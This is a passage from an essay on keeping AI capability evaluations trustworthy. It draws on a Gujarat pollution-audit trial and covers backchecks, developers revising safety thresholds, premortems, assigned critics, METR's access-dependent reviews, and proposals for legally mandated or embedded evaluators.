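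The trial changed the auditors' incentives without asking them to think differently. Many must have known their figures were false, since they hadn't taken the readings, so the trial mostly shows how to reduce deliberate misreporting. The new system may do less for people like the buyers' and sellers' agents, who believed their own biased estimates even when they earned money for accuracy. But it could help with sincere bias too, because an auditor whom the plant didn't choose has less reason to want it to pass, and a second measurement can catch an honest mistake.

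No developer or regulator seems to have tried the whole package on AI evaluations. It might look like this:

| In Gujarat | For a capability evaluation | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Random auditor | A regulator draws an evaluator from an approved list | Few groups have the skills, and developers must trust them with secrets |
| Central pool | All large developers pay into one fund | Developers may lobby over its size |
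| Backchecks | A second group reruns a random fifth of the tests without seeing the first scores | Both groups may use the same weak elicitation |
| Accuracy pay | Evaluators earn more when the second group gets similar scores | Evaluators may stick to easy, standard tests |

Backchecking a fifth of the results is a stronger deterrent than it sounds. If an evaluator falsifies ten results and each independently has a 20% chance of being rechecked, the chance that at least one is rechecked is 1 − 0.8^10, or about 89%. The chance is the same whether the evaluator exaggerates danger or hides it. But a backcheck can only test claims that can be measured again, such as "the model solved 21 of 40 tasks", and not judgments such as "the remaining risk is acceptable".

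### Thresholds that move

A preregistered threshold protects a decision only while the company keeps it, and AI developers can rewrite their own rules. In April 2025, OpenAI revised its safety framework to let it relax its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It promised to confirm first that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and check that the adjustment wouldn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.

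In May 2025, Anthropic narrowed the security requirements in a stricter set of safeguards so that they no longer covered theft by certain insiders. Eight days later, it applied those safeguards to a new model for the first time. But it did so as a precaution, before it had established that the model needed them, which it probably would not have done if it had wanted only to make the release easier.

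Anthropic made a larger change in February 2026, the same month as its inconclusive staff survey on Claude Opus 4.6. It dropped its promise not to train more capable models unless it already had adequate safeguards. The company said that it often couldn't tell clearly from its tests whether a model had passed a threshold, and that one company might not be able to achieve the strictest safeguards without help. It also argued that a company that paused alone would leave the lead to less careful developers.

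The first reason is good because neither the survey nor the automated tests had settled the question. The argument about competitors is a weaker reason for changing the rule in 2026, because Anthropic already had competitors when it made the promise in 2023. Anthropic answers that it had hoped other developers and governments would adopt similar rules, and they mostly hadn't. All of this may be true, but Anthropic might still have been slower to act on it if its models had been nowhere near the threshold, and outsiders can't tell from the timing alone whether it would have been.

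A company could make such changes easier to judge by applying a new threshold only to models it hasn't yet tested. If it can't wait, it could publish the verdicts under both the old and new thresholds. It would be fair to ask the same of a campaign group that names a test as its warning sign, then picks another after models do badly on the first.

### One-line opposites, orphaned lists and mild critics

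A team under deadline pressure can complete consider-the-opposite with a single sentence, such as "We considered whether the tests might understate the model's abilities and concluded that they do not." That fills in the template and gives a manager no obvious reason to object. There seems to be no documented AI case of this, but companies rarely publish such notes, so the lack of cases is weak evidence that it doesn't happen. The procedure relies on private honesty, so it can't stop someone who just wants to finish the form. A reviewer could at least return any entry that doesn't name a specific test and a specific flaw.

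Premortems are more useful when people are reluctant to speak up, since everyone has to write something and nobody has to attack the plan. The pressure returns after the meeting, when someone has to find time to address each cause of failure. If the evaluation lead is already working weekends to meet the release date, "rerun the tests with triple the time" may stay on the list until the model is out. The game developers who identified excessive complexity but kept their plans show how easily this happens. No published AI case seems to trace a failure to a premortem item that nobody was assigned. The company could require the person who approves the release to sign beside every unfinished item, so that each dropped check is a deliberate decision by a named person.

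Organizational pressure can influence both the choice of an assigned critic and her review. Managers who want a quick release may sincerely prefer someone "constructive", and a critic who wants the role again can learn which objections they welcome. No documented case shows an AI developer choosing a critic because she was mild, but such a choice would be hard to detect, since a sound report would also get a mild review. Testing whether the critic finds errors planted in an old report would help distinguish a mild critic from a sound report. The company could also appoint her for a fixed term that the release team can't shorten.

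### Reviewers who need to be invited back

External reviewers don't answer to the developer's managers, but they depend on the developer for access. Unlike the Gujarat auditors, METR doesn't take payment for its evaluations from the companies it evaluates. But it needs models, documents and interviews from them, and a company that disliked one review could decline to take part in the next.

METR signed a nondisclosure agreement with Anthropic that let the company check METR's October 2025 review before publication. METR understood informally that the check was for preventing leaks of confidential information, not for approving the review's conclusions. Anthropic made no changes. The company could also veto publication of METR's May 2026 review, and again redacted nothing.

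Even an unused veto can influence a review, because reviewers may leave out whatever they expect the company to reject. METR says the 2025 check led to no changes in its conclusions or tone. Its 2026 review is better evidence of independence, since METR openly called Anthropic's evidence inadequate. Anthropic still let METR investigate it for 11 weeks later that year. There seems to be no documented case of a developer ending a reviewer's access over a critical report, although such a decision could easily stay private.

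In 2025, METR also tried to reach employees who might otherwise stay silent. It asked Anthropic to let staff see the company's answers to METR's list of assumptions, so that they could notice any false ones. It also asked whether anyone had made a whistleblowing complaint about the risk report. Anthropic said it had received no reports that it had broken its safety policy on sabotage risks. Anthropic openly asked for interview volunteers on Slack, and METR could contact them and other employees privately. Volunteers may be more comfortable with the company's position than people who don't come forward, so a reviewer would learn more by picking some interviewees at random from a staff list.

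### Audits by law and evaluators inside the laboratories

Laws could make reviewers less dependent on an invitation from the developer. Illinois passed the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier AI developers, starting in 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

Gujarat also required audits by law, certified outside auditors and penalized false reports, yet auditors still misreported 29% of readings. The reliability of AI audits will therefore depend heavily on who chooses and pays the auditors, and on whether anyone repeats some of their tests. If developers can pick from competing firms, a firm with a reputation for raising problems may lose business. An auditor paid by the state could have the opposite incentive if officials reward it for the number of faults it finds.

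Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), proposing legislation that would require risk assessments and outside testing, place evaluators inside the laboratories, and let the government block risky training. Evaluators who work there every day could notice a dropped test or a worried engineer that a visiting reviewer would miss, and could report problems before the company announced a release date.

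The evaluators would also eat lunch with the people they evaluate. In the second buyer and seller experiment, agents who had chatted with their clients were not significantly more biased than those who hadn't, but a few minutes of small talk is weak evidence about the effect of a year in the same office. It would help if an outside body employed the evaluators, decided their promotions and moved them between companies. The evaluators would also need a direct line to someone who can stop a training run. The Thiokol engineers had no such line to anyone who could stop the Challenger launch.

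David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning that an industry has bent regulation to serve itself, Axios reports in *AI leaders beg* (December 2026). Established companies can benefit from expensive rules that smaller rivals struggle to afford, and they can gain influence over officials who rely on their expertise. Anthropic is a leading developer, so the suspicion is reasonable. But opponents of regulation can have a stake in the outcome too, and we can't tell from either side's motives whether inside evaluators would make safety judgments more accurate.

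The details of the law would be better evidence. The charge would be strong if Anthropic could choose its own evaluators or help write the tests its rivals must pass. It would be much weaker if an independent body assigned the evaluators, the largest developers paid for them, and the rules exempted companies too small to train a frontier model.
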